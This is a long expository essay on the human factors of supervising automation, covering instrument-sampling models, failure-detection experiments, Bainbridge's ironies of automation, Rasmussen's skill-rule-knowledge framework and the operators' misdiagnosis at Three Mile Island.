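Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, reported that the simulation correlated well with the pilots' eye movements. This was a much more realistic test than the six dials, but three pilots on one approach are a small sample. The pilots' answers to a questionnaire after the flights also helped set some of the model's values. It asked how important each instrument was and how large a deviation would make them correct it or panic. The match therefore shows that the model can reproduce how pilots divide their looks when it is given some information about their priorities. Predicting where a new crew would look in a new cockpit from the design alone, which was the original aim, would be harder.

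Estimating attention from how much the instruments move is also harder when the pilot is controlling the aircraft. The more closely she holds her altitude, the less the altimeter moves, but she may have to look at it more often to do so. A designer who relied on the altimeter's movement would then underestimate how often she looks at it.

Later eye-movement studies supported the main parts of both theories. From the early 2000s, Wickens and others used a model in which people look where they expect frequent changes, as Senders had proposed, and where the information is valuable, as Carbonell had proposed. The model also includes how noticeable a display is and how much effort it takes to look there. It closely matched how pilots in simulators divided their looks. In 2018, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment and 86 people,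 compared with his five students, and confirmed that people look more often at faster dials.

### What a look is worth

Carbonell's model sets the order in which the supervisor looks at instruments, but not how much of her time she should spend looking. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, treated that as an economic decision. In his model, the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information she has. Before looking, she can consider the readings she might get and what she would do about each. The look is worth the improvement she expects in the results, minus the cost of looking. A second look immediately after the first would bring almost no improvement, because she would leave the controls as they were.

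Suppose a furnace drifts after each reset, and the operator loses points at a rate that starts at zero and rises by 0.3 points per minute every minute. If she checks and resets it every *T* minutes, she loses an average of 0.15*T* points a minute to drift. If each check also takes her away from 15 points' worth of other work, she loses another 15/*T* points a minute. Her total loss is lowest when *T* is ten minutes, at 3 points a minute. Checking every five or twenty minutes raises it to 3.75. If each check took her away from only a quarter as much work, the best interval would halve to five minutes.

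This approach also gives researchers a way to judge complacency, since they can hardly say that an operator checks too seldom without some estimate of how often she should check. To use it, they have to assign numbers to the payoffs, which is easier for a furnace than for an aircraft, where the losses include people's lives.

In a related task, Sheridan and Rouse compared people's choices with an optimal strategy. The subjects predicted a randomly varying signal at their own pace and chose how far ahead to predict. They tended to avoid long intervals even when the optimal strategy called for them. Sheridan and Rouse also calculated the task settings that would have made each person's choices nearly optimal, and used the difference between these and the true settings to measure how far the person had departed from the optimal strategy.

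In March 1976, researchers met at Berchtesgaden for a NATO symposium on monitoring behaviour and supervisory control. Sheridan and Gunnar Johannsen, a German engineer, edited the proceedings, which brought this work together with research on how people control vehicles and industrial processes. Sheridan contributed a paper that worked towards a general model of supervisory control. Senders and Posner (1976), in *A Queueing Model of Monitoring and Supervisory Behaviour*, returned to the idea of instruments waiting in line. Posner had worked on the mathematics of closed queues, in which a fixed group of customers keeps coming back. Instruments form a similar queue because each one needs reading again some time after the operator looks away.

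### More tasks than time

Besides reading the instruments, the supervisor must fix any problems she finds, which can take time. Tulga, a doctoral student of Sheridan's, studied how people choose among such tasks, and the two published the results in 1980.

Tasks appeared on a computer screen as blocks, at random times and at different distances from a deadline, and moved towards it at a steady speed. A block's dimensions showed how long the task would take and how much it was worth. The subject worked on one block at a time, in any order she chose, and earned points for the work she did before the deadline.

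To find the best possible score, the researchers used dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of choices by working out the value of each position the choices could lead to. The best order depends on how busy the operator is. Suppose one task is worth 10 points, takes six seconds and is due in twelve, while another is worth 6 points, takes six seconds and is due in six. An operator who starts with the more urgent task finishes both and earns 16 points, while one who starts with the more valuable task misses the other and earns 10. But if new 10-point tasks keep arriving faster than she can do them, she should ignore the 6-point tasks. Under a heavy load, the best policy was to choose the most valuable task and disregard the deadlines.

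Subjects came close to the best policy and also changed their approach in this way when there was too much to do. But the display showed them the value, length and deadline of every task, which a real control room rarely does. An operator facing several alarms may have to estimate all three.

The subjects reported the highest workload when they could only just keep up by planning carefully. When more tasks arrived and they had to abandon some, they reported a lower workload. A supervisor may therefore report that her work has become easier because she has stopped trying to do all of it.

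## Detecting a failure and taking back control

An operator who looks at the right display still has to recognise that something is wrong, and may then have to take over. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tested whether a person who only watches an automatic system notices a fault sooner than a person who is steering, and got opposite answers. The question mattered to aircraft designers because the answer could be a reason either to keep the pilot in the control loop or to take her out of it.

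### Why steering might help or hinder

Suppose a fault changes how an aircraft responds to its stick, so that holding the stick to one side makes the nose swing faster and faster instead of at a steady speed. A pilot flying by hand sees the nose overshoot and also finds herself making quicker, sharper movements to stop it, while a pilot watching an autopilot has only the instruments to go by.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), at the University of Illinois, set out the arguments on both sides in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*. A person who steers knows what she commanded and can compare it with what happened. Someone watching an autopilot cannot easily tell whether a movement is the autopilot's correction or the effect of a gust, so she has a vaguer idea of normal behaviour.

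But steering can also hide a fault. If the pilot quickly adapts to the change, as McRuer found that people do, the aircraft stays on course and the instruments look normal. The only remaining sign is how her hands are moving, and people tend to give this less weight than what they see. Wickens and Kessel cited McDonnell's earlier observation of operators adapting successfully to a change without detecting it. Steering also takes attention that someone who was only monitoring could use to look for faults.

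### Experiments with opposite results

In 1969 Laurence Young, an engineer at MIT, described an experiment in which people had to report sudden changes in how a simulated system responded to its controls. Some steered the system, and others watched the display produced by someone else's steering. The watchers took two to five times as long to notice a change.

Ephrath and Curry (1977) reported the opposite in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings in zero visibility. The autopilot controlled both the left-right and up-down directions, only one of them, or neither, so a pilot could be steering in one direction while monitoring the other. The pilots noticed a failure significantly faster in a direction the autopilot was flying. According to Gawron (2019) in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research, they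 missed failures only in a direction they were flying themselves.

Wickens and Kessel wanted to know whether workload explained the conflict, since landing an aircraft takes more effort than Young's task. They had five flight students use a joystick to keep a cursor on a target moving around a small screen. Occasionally the computer changed the joystick's effect, much as in the example of the aircraft's stick. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they did not pull it within six seconds, the computer restored the normal setting and the failure counted as missed.

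On half the trials an autopilot steered and the student only watched. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot so that its errors were about as large as that student's own. On some trials the student also had to balance an unstable pointer with his other hand, at an easy or a hard setting. Each student faced 30 failures in each condition. The table gives the average share of failures that the five students caught.

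| Second task | Caught while steering | Caught while monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 69% |
| Easy | 40% | 64% |
| Hard | 35% | 52% |

The students reacted considerably faster when they were steering, and Wickens and Kessel concluded that the results supported Young. But the table shows that with no second task, all five students caught more failures by monitoring, which makes that conclusion less secure. Wickens and Kessel called steering "only slightly less accurate", using a measure that also accounts for false alarms, which were somewhat more common in monitoring. The reaction times also exclude missed failures, and when steering, the students made most of their detections early. The results therefore probably favour steering for a fault that becomes dangerous within a second or two, and monitoring for one that allows more time.

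The students' hand movements sped up after a failure and before they pulled the trigger, which fits the idea that they noticed the change partly through their hands. Gawron describes a later test in which Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance, expecting students who were steering to detect fewer changes, but it made no difference. That may be a weak test, because people can sense how far and how fast their hands are moving even without resistance.

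### Can workload explain the conflict?

Ephrath and Young (1981) took up the disagreement in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*. According to Bainbridge's summary in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), they found that people controlling a single loop detected failures better by hand, while pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot. Workload could explain the difference, since a person with one thing to steer can also attend to signs of a fault, but a pilot flying a whole aircraft may not be able to. Also in 1981, William Rouse, an engineer who studied how people and computers share work, argued that steering helps only if it provides cues about the fault and leaves the person enough attention to use them.

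Workload alone doesn't explain the results well. In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, the second task worsened detection by about the same amount whether the students steered or monitored. Ephrath and Curry also separated the effect of workload from that of the pilot's role, and concluded that the role, steering or monitoring, had the dominant effect on detection.

Wickens and Kessel thought the kind of fault mattered more. In Ephrath's work the fault gradually pushed the aircraft off its path. A pilot can correct for that without changing how she flies, so she feels nothing unusual and may think wind is causing the drift. The faults in Young's work forced people to change how they steered. This account is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their subjects, displays and workload, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. Rouse's explanation has the advantage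 of allowing for both the cues and the workload.

A study that Parasuraman and three colleagues described in 1996 fits less well with the idea that automation helps most when people are busy. According to Gawron, people who did a tracking task, a fuel task and an engine task by hand caught 70% of engine malfunctions, but they caught less than 40% when a computer handled the engines and they only monitored it. Automating the engines presumably freed some of their attention, but they evidently did not give enough of it to the engines.

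Wickens and Kessel suspected that their earlier experiment had understated the benefit of steering, because each student did both jobs and could apply what he learned by steering to monitoring. Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, with 18 people who either steered or monitored. This time those who steered detected faults faster and more accurately. Experience of steering then made people better at monitoring, but experience of monitoring did not help them detect faults while steering. People who had steered before monitoring also relied on different cues from those who had only monitored.

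### From noticing to taking over

A pilot who notices a failure still has to work out what has failed before she can correct it. In 1968, Vreuls and three colleagues made the autopilot fail during simulated final approaches. In some runs it stopped steering, so the aircraft carried on as before until something disturbed it. Pilots missed 39 of these 216 failures. When the autopilot drifted off course at a quarter of a degree per second, they missed only 5 of 216.

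Without a warning light, the pilots took 15.7 seconds on average to notice that the autopilot had stopped, and 7.2 seconds to notice the drift. An airliner on final approach descends at about 3.5 metres per second, so it loses about 55 metres in 15.7 seconds. Some pilots then misidentified the direction that had failed, or switched off the wrong part of the autopilot or all of it.

Individual responses can be much slower than these averages. In 1996, Beringer tested 29 pilots in a simulator, and they took 21 to 85 seconds to respond to a slow, unwanted change in pitch. In a follow-up with other pilots, the slowest response to a drifting attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, took more than four minutes. A designer who counts on the pilot as a backup therefore has to allow for the slowest responses as well as the average.

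### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why an operator who must detect a failure and take back control is likely to do badly. Her paper "Ironies of Automation", first presented in 1982 at a conference in Baden-Baden, deals mainly with industrial plants. She defined an irony as a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

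She started with the designer, who may see operators as unreliable and try to design them out of the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also cannot remove operators completely, because some tasks are too difficult to automate. Operators are left with those tasks, which may have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to helping with them. Mostly, operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

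Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's research on vigilance, wrote that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking a person to check a computer's decisions. Engineers install the computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator cannot repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess them either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule because some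 answers are easier to check than to work out. Someone who could not have planned the best route for Whitney's jaws could still see them hit a block.

Automation can also hide the evidence a monitor needs. Suppose a tank starts to leak, and an automatic controller opens the supply valve further to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open. Then it falls, and the operator has to take over when the leak is already too large for the controller to correct.

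An operator who takes over by hand needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the plant. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. In terms of the pilot's heading equation, the experienced operator has learned the right *K* for the delay τ. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine control of "gain and timing". An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore make the process swing, and she may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections.

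The operator also needs to know how the plant works and what it is doing now. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a subject someone passed an exam in at school and has not thought about since. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who is monitoring an automated plant and suddenly has to act has no time to prepare in this way.

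Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained under manual control, and that later generations would not have these skills. Kessel and Wickens's transfer experiment supports the first part of this concern, since steering made people better monitors, but it does not show how quickly the skill fades.

### Have pilots lost their skills?

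In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann reported a test in which 126 airline pilots flew a simulated landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. This supports Bainbridge's claim that manual skill declines without practice, although the study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time.

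In 2014 Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' manual control and their scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

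The two results are compatible, because a pilot can become less precise and still fly competently. Together they suggest that Bainbridge was right about both kinds of skill, but that the loss of mental skills may be the more serious problem, since a pilot who does not know where the aircraft is, or which instrument to trust, can fly the wrong course even with good manual control.

In an experiment that Gawron also reviews, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two computer aids for finding faults on a ship. Both aids gave the same advice, but one required the student to enter readings from the affected systems, while the other did the whole diagnosis. Students with the fully automatic aid took more incorrect actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, students who had entered the readings themselves diagnosed faults in a more structured way. Because the students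 were still learning, the experiment suggests that automation can weaken diagnosis by preventing the skill from developing, which was Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators.

### What Bainbridge recommended

Bainbridge wanted alarms for any rare event that an operator must notice quickly and, if necessary, alarms to show that other alarms had failed. In Vreuls's experiment, pilots missed fewer failures when they had a warning light, which supports the use of alarms. But Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights would confuse the operator. She also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse, and should monitor the plant for unusual movements. In the tank example, an alarm could sound when the supply valve was unusually far open, even though the level was still normal.

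Her advice on takeover depended on the time available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can learn a few responses so thoroughly that they carry them out at once and gain time to think.

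To preserve manual skill, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Where operators can't practice on the real process, she recommended simulators. A simple simulator can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that recent practice is important supports this advice.

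Bainbridge thought that if the operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

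Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so operators have to recognise when the instructions do not fit and work out what to do. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the profession that designs such systems, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, though few of its solutions would work without that variation.

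Training also becomes more important as automation improves, because operators whose plant almost never fails get hardly any practice at diagnosis on the job. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching operators general strategies for solving problems with the information they have.

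## How operators understand a plant: Rasmussen's framework and Three Mile Island

An operator facing a fault that nobody foresaw has to work out what the plant is doing and what it will do next. To do this, she needs a mental model, an internal picture of how the plant works that lets her predict and explain its behaviour. The British psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people form internal representations of the world. In the 1960s, researchers began looking for such models in people who ran industrial processes so slow that quick reflexes hardly mattered.

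### Water baths and furnaces

In a paper mill studied by R. J. Beishon, a change at the start of the process showed up in the paper four minutes later and 50 yards away. E. R. F. W. Crossman and J. E. Cooke had studied this kind of delay in the laboratory in 1962 with a water bath, whose temperature keeps changing long after someone adjusts the heater. People learned to act before the thermometer showed an error.

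Suppose an operator wants to heat a bath of water from 20 degrees to 60. Full heat would eventually bring the water to 100, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every 20 minutes, and half heat would eventually bring it to 60. On full heat the water reaches 60 in about 14 minutes, but the thermometer lags two minutes behind. A beginner who waits for it to read 60 turns the heater down when the water is at nearly 64. Someone who knows how the bath behaves switches to half heat after 14 minutes and leaves it alone.

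Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, reported that Cooke had also found signs of a mental model in what people said while controlling a slow process. But acting ahead doesn't prove that a person has a mental model, because she may just remember that the heater should go to half when the thermometer reads about 56 and is rising. Bainbridge cited a finding that, at least for simple tasks, control with an explicit model and control without one can be mathematically equivalent. If the plant changes, for example because someone fits a stronger heater, the remembered setting will be wrong, but a person with a model can work out a new one.

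Bainbridge's own study dealt with the electricity supply to five steel furnaces. The electricity board allowed the steelworks a fixed amount in each half-hour and charged heavy penalties for any excess. The operator could cut the supply to a furnace, but doing so at some stages spoiled the steel. He made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few to show how he reached his decisions. University students did about as well as experienced operators on measures of control. Bainbridge therefore had both groups think aloud while they ran a computer simulation of the furnaces, and analysed the transcripts, or verbal protocols, phrase by phrase.

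Suppose the furnaces are allowed an average of 50 megawatts over a half-hour, and they draw 60 for the first 15 minutes. A beginner sees the excess and cuts power to a furnace. An experienced operator does nothing, because he knows that one furnace is about to finish a stage, which will bring the total down to 40 for the rest of the half-hour. Bainbridge found that beginners at first reacted only to errors and slowly learned to take coming events into account. Some experienced operators calculated, in kilowatt-hours, the effect of a future change.

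While power use was acceptable, the operators reviewed each furnace in turn, noting what it was doing and what it would do next. When power use was unacceptable, they looked for a coming change that would cancel the error, and chose a furnace to cut only if they found none. Bainbridge called what an operator remembered from these reviews his "mental picture" of the current state of the process. His mental model is his more lasting knowledge of how the process works. An operator with a good model could still have an out-of-date picture. He might decide to cut the power when a certain furnace changed stage, then do so even though a change in another furnace had made the cut unnecessary, an action nobody could have explained without the protocol.

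*The Influence of Display type on Decision Making* (2021), another account of the furnace task, adds that the operators based their decisions on rough estimates of the readings. It therefore treats the ability to sort a quantity into categories as more relevant to such decisions than the ability to read numbers exactly.

Bainbridge acknowledged that protocols have a weakness. Once people have made a decision many times, it becomes a habit and they stop mentioning it. Her operators usually announced how large a change they would make without giving a reason.

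### Quick checks in the workshop

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, ran into the same difficulty with power-station operators. His group at Risø, the research establishment of the Danish Atomic Energy Commission, began with reactor control rooms. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) lists a prototype digital console for a research reactor, two field studies of professionals at work and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error. Psychology had no ready-made method for studying people in their real jobs, and Rasmussen said that entering the field felt like "rushing in where angels fear to tread" (quoted in Kant, 2016, *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*).

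Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, described protocols recorded while operators started up power stations. The operators rarely mentioned exact readings, planned little aloud and seemed to know where to look. They reported detailed reasoning only when something unfamiliar came up, which happened too rarely to study. So he turned to people who deal with faults every day, the technicians who repair electronic instruments. He and his colleague A. Jensen analysed 40 protocols in detail and published the study in 1974.

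The technicians usually moved quickly from one measuring point to the next, comparing each reading with its normal value and judging it good or bad. They seldom studied the symptoms, consulted the circuit diagram and deduced which part had failed, as an engineer might expect. Their mental model was something like a street map of the usual routes that signals take through electronic equipment, marked with convenient places to measure. They needed to know little about how the particular instrument worked.

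Making many quick checks wastes information, since careful reasoning from the first few measurements might have led straight to the fault. But it saves effort and often time. Suppose a technician needs 20 quick checks of 15 seconds each, or five minutes. By reasoning, she could find the fault with only four checks, but if she had to think for three minutes before each one, the job would take 13 minutes. She can also use the quick method on an instrument she has never seen.

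The careful method becomes faster when checks are slow. If each check takes five minutes because the equipment is dangerous to open, the quick method takes 100 minutes and the careful one 32. Rasmussen reported that technicians did reason carefully about the system when measurements were risky or unpleasant to make, so they were able to do it but usually had good reason not to in the workshop.

The technicians also stuck to familiar searches even when a little thought about the readings would have offered a short cut. Rasmussen thought the same tendency explained many accidents in process plants, in which operators took a procedure that worked for normal running or for common faults, such as a broken instrument, and applied it to a more serious problem. In his view, operators were generally able to reason about such problems, and the question was usually whether they would do so under actual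 working conditions.

Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, asked how people can recognise faces and drive through heavy traffic when laboratory experiments suggested that they can handle very little information at a time. He proposed that people have a slow conscious processor for reasoning and improvising, and a fast subconscious one that runs practised routines and keeps an up-to-date model of the surroundings. The report opens with a passage from Xavier de Maistre, who describes toasting bread at the fire while his mind is elsewhere. When a burning log rolls onto the hearth, he reaches for the hot tongs without thinking and burns his fingers.

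### Signals, signs and symbols

By 1983 Rasmussen had developed these ideas into a framework with three levels of behaviour, each with its own way of using information.

In skill-based behaviour, a person carries out a practised movement smoothly and without conscious control. She receives information as signals, which are continuous measures of where things are and how they are moving. Skilled movement relies heavily on prediction. Rasmussen cited a finding that people following a swinging target stop correcting errors and produce the rhythm themselves once the target reaches somewhere between half a swing and one swing per second.

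In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which she may have learned from experience, a colleague or a manual. She treats a reading as a sign that a rule applies. She can usually state the rule, but she does not need to know why it works.

In knowledge-based behaviour, the operator has no rule that fits, so she has to form a goal, use her mental model to work out what different plans would do, and choose one. She treats readings as symbols that stand for properties of the plant, and she can use them to reason about causes. The name is a little misleading, since skills and rules are also knowledge, but only at this level does she reason from a model.

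Rasmussen illustrated signals, signs and symbols with a flowmeter. Suppose an operator is adjusting a valve by hand to keep the flow at a set value. The distance of the needle from the mark is a signal, and she turns the valve until the needle reaches the mark. Later she closes the valve, and the needle settles a little above zero. She knows from experience that this meter drifts, so the reading is a sign that she should recalibrate it. If the needle still stands above zero after that, she has no further rule to follow, so she treats the same reading as a symbol and considers what it means physically. Perhaps water is still flowing through the pipe because the valve leaks.

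The same reading can serve as a signal, a sign or a symbol, depending on what the person expects and intends, so a designer cannot make a display a symbol by putting more information on it. Operators also get no cue that they need to start reasoning, so they may keep looking for the right rule when none exists.

The framework also explains why the older models of manual control worked. A well-practised person adapts to the machine so thoroughly that her behaviour depends mostly on the machine, as McRuer had found with pilots. Engineers could therefore predict it with equations. They could not predict in this way how a person would reason about an unfamiliar fault, because her choices depend on what she knows and which strategy she prefers.

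### The decision ladder

Before 1983, Rasmussen had mapped the thinking between noticing a problem and acting on it. He drew it as a ladder, with analysis of the situation going up one side and planning of the response coming down the other. The table shows an operator's steps on the ladder after an alarm for a low level in a cooling-water tank.

| Step | What the operator concludes or does |
| --- | --- |
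| Alert | An alarm has sounded |
| Observe | The level is falling although the supply valve is fully open |
| Identify the state | Water is leaving faster than it enters, so the tank is probably leaking |
| Interpret the consequences | The machine it cools will overheat in 20 minutes |
| Choose the goal | Save the machine, even if production stops |
| Define the task | Shut the machine down and cool it from the standby tank meanwhile |
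| Plan the procedure | Open the standby supply, reduce the load, then stop the machine |
| Act | She carries out the plan |

A novice has to work through every step of the ladder, but an experienced operator takes shortcuts. She may recognize a leak from the panel as a whole without considering each reading, or associate the alarm directly with opening the standby supply. Rasmussen thought that these shortcuts greatly increased what a person could handle, because they skipped the slow conscious reasoning at the top of the ladder, which operators used only when they noticed that the situation was uncertain or ambiguous.

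This is also dangerous, because the same alarm can have different causes. Suppose that nine times out of ten the alarm comes from a faulty level gauge, and the operator has learned to reset it. The tenth time, the tank is leaking, and the reset wastes some of her 20 minutes. She can't distinguish the two cases from the alarm alone, so she has to go back and identify the state of the tank.

### From purpose to physical form

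A person has to describe a plant to identify its state, and Rasmussen found in protocols that people moved between different kinds of description. He arranged these in a hierarchy of five levels, which the table applies to the cooling water of a nuclear reactor.

| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Generate electricity without releasing radioactive material |
| Abstract function | Balance the water and energy entering the system with what leaves it |
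| General function | Cool the core and control the pressure |
| Physical function | A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high |
| Physical form | The valve's size, material and position |

The reasons for a part come from the levels above it in the table, starting with the plant's purpose. The reactor has a relief valve to limit the pressure, so that the pipes stay intact and the radioactive material stays inside. The causes of a failure come from the levels below. A worn part can stop the valve from closing, which lets water escape and upsets the water balance until the core is no longer cooled.

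An operator can use this to simplify the search for a leak. Hundreds of valves and joints could be leaking, but a leak in any of them has the same effect on the water balance. If she knows how much water is going in and how much remains, she can tell that there is a leak before she knows where it is. The crew at Three Mile Island lacked this understanding for more than two hours.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

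At about four in the morning, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's own cooling water, which now grew hotter and rose in pressure. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let some of this water out, and the reactor shut down automatically. After about 13 seconds the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, and the control system switched off the power that held it open, but the valve stuck open.

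A lamp on the control panel showed whether the valve had power. When the lamp went out, the crew concluded that the valve was shut. No lamp showed the valve's actual position.

The reactor was still producing heat, as reactors do for days after they stop, and it was losing the water needed to carry that heat away. High-pressure injection pumps came on automatically after two minutes and began adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 400 litres a minute.

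They did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The pressuriser is a tall tank connected to the cooling system. It normally holds water with a cushion of steam on top, and the crew uses its water level to judge how much water is in the whole system. If the tank fills completely, the cushion disappears and a small disturbance can cause a damaging surge in pressure, so the operators had learned never to let it fill.

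The stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped, the pressure fell so far that water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser, raising its level even as the system lost water. During the first 100 minutes the system lost about 120,000 litres, more than a third of its contents, or an average of 1,200 litres a minute. If the crew had left the pumps alone, they would have put in about three times as much as was escaping.

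More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Airliner crews also had a growing number of warnings to deal with.

The crew did have evidence of the open valve, but they had a familiar explanation for each piece of it.

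| What the crew saw | The rule or habit they followed | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The valve's lamp was out | No lamp means a closed valve | The valve had no power but was stuck open |
| The pipe leading from the valve was hot | That pipe always ran hot, because a valve leaked slightly | Steam was pouring through it |
| The pressuriser level was rising | A high level means too much water, so reduce the injection | Steam was pushing the remaining water into the tank |
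| The main cooling pumps were shaking | Stop pumps that vibrate, before they break | The pumps were moving a mixture of water and steam |

A written procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200 degrees Fahrenheit (93 degrees Celsius) as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe had been running close to that temperature before the accident, so the crew had stopped treating the reading as a warning. The instruments for the drain tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of a panel, out of sight from the main console.

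The crew turned off the last main cooling pumps an hour and forty minutes into the accident, and the top of the core was soon out of the water. At 6.22 they closed a backup valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. Most accounts credit the decision to close it to Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted. The reactor building held nearly all the radioactive material.

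Edward Frederick, who had reduced the injection, told Congress that he had thought the high level was due to too much water. "I was interpreting the gage based on the emergency procedure," he said. That procedure covered the accidents that designers had anticipated, and he pointed out that the instruments could be misleading in others. Faust said that the crew had considered several procedures and were still deciding which to follow. Rasmussen quoted both men in 1983. In his terms, the operators read the level as a sign, but they needed to read it as a symbol and ask what could raise it.

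Rasmussen was choosing examples for a framework he already had, so the testimony illustrates the framework but does not test it. But he had warned three years before the accident that operators would apply procedures for common conditions to rare ones and would blame instruments. Later on the morning of the accident, an engineer discounted very high temperature readings from the core, partly because other readings taken with them were implausibly low.

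The crew also had to infer the water level around the core, because no instrument measured it. Comparing the temperature with the pressure would have shown them that the water must be boiling, but their training hadn't directed them to do that. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut the injection when the pressurizer level rose. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power. Since two crews made the same mistake, their shared training is a better explanation than the failings of any one operator. Bainbridge's concern that operators lose diagnostic skill for lack of practice applies less well here, because nobody had taught these operators this diagnosis.

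### Can anyone tell the levels apart?

Critics object that the levels overlap. A driver changes gear by skill while she follows the rule for a roundabout and works out how to avoid a closed road. Rasmussen agreed that the levels interact and that the boundary between skill and rule depends on training and attention. He wanted to separate ways of using information, and one person can use several at once. This answers the objection to the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to assign each error in an accident report to a single level.

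Frederick's decision shows how hard that is. It looks rule-based, because he saw a high level and did what the rule required. But he also said he thought the system contained too much water, which is a statement about a cause, so an analyst could equally call the decision knowledge-based reasoning from a wrong model. The classification matters because the remedy for a rule-based error is better rules, while the remedy for a knowledge-based error is a better understanding of the plant.

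Rasmussen inferred how operators were thinking from the words they used. An operator who says "level high, throttle back" is naming a condition and an action, while one who says "the water must be going somewhere" is reasoning about the plant. This method helps when someone recorded the operator speaking at the time. It is less useful for skilled routines, which people cannot describe, and for interviews months later, when operators have had time to find reasons for what they did.

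A more damaging objection is that the framework can describe almost any behaviour afterwards but predicts little beforehand. In 1984 a group of American engineers tried to get numbers out of it. Their formula, the human cognitive reliability correlation, gave the chance that a control-room crew would not yet have responded after a time *t*:

*P* = exp{ −[ (*t*/*T* − γ)/η ]^β }

*T* is the time within which half of all crews respond, and γ, η and β take different values for each level. If crews have twice as long as *T*, the formula predicts that about 2% will not have responded in a skill-based task, 12% in a rule-based task and 19% in a knowledge-based one. Later experiments with crews in power-station simulators did not support sorting response times by these three levels, and the engineers replaced them with a classification based on the cues crews had to respond to.

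Rasmussen had not claimed that the levels would produce such numbers. He thought that a designer needed a qualitative model to predict which kind of behaviour a display would bring about, and could use quantitative models for details within each kind. This division is reasonable, but the qualitative prediction also needs testing. Rasmussen accepted this and argued that researchers should examine the cases where a model fails, because matching successful performance is only weak evidence for a model.

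### What the framework is used for now

Rasmussen's levels have lasted longest as a way to classify errors. James Reason, a British psychologist, built his widely used model of human error on them. Johnson's University of Glasgow lecture notes, *Rasmussen*, list misclassifying a situation and applying the wrong rule as typical rule-based errors, and both fit Three Mile Island. *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) still explains signals, signs and symbols, but as three types of information. This description misses that the same information can play all three roles, as the flowmeter reading does in Rasmussen's example.

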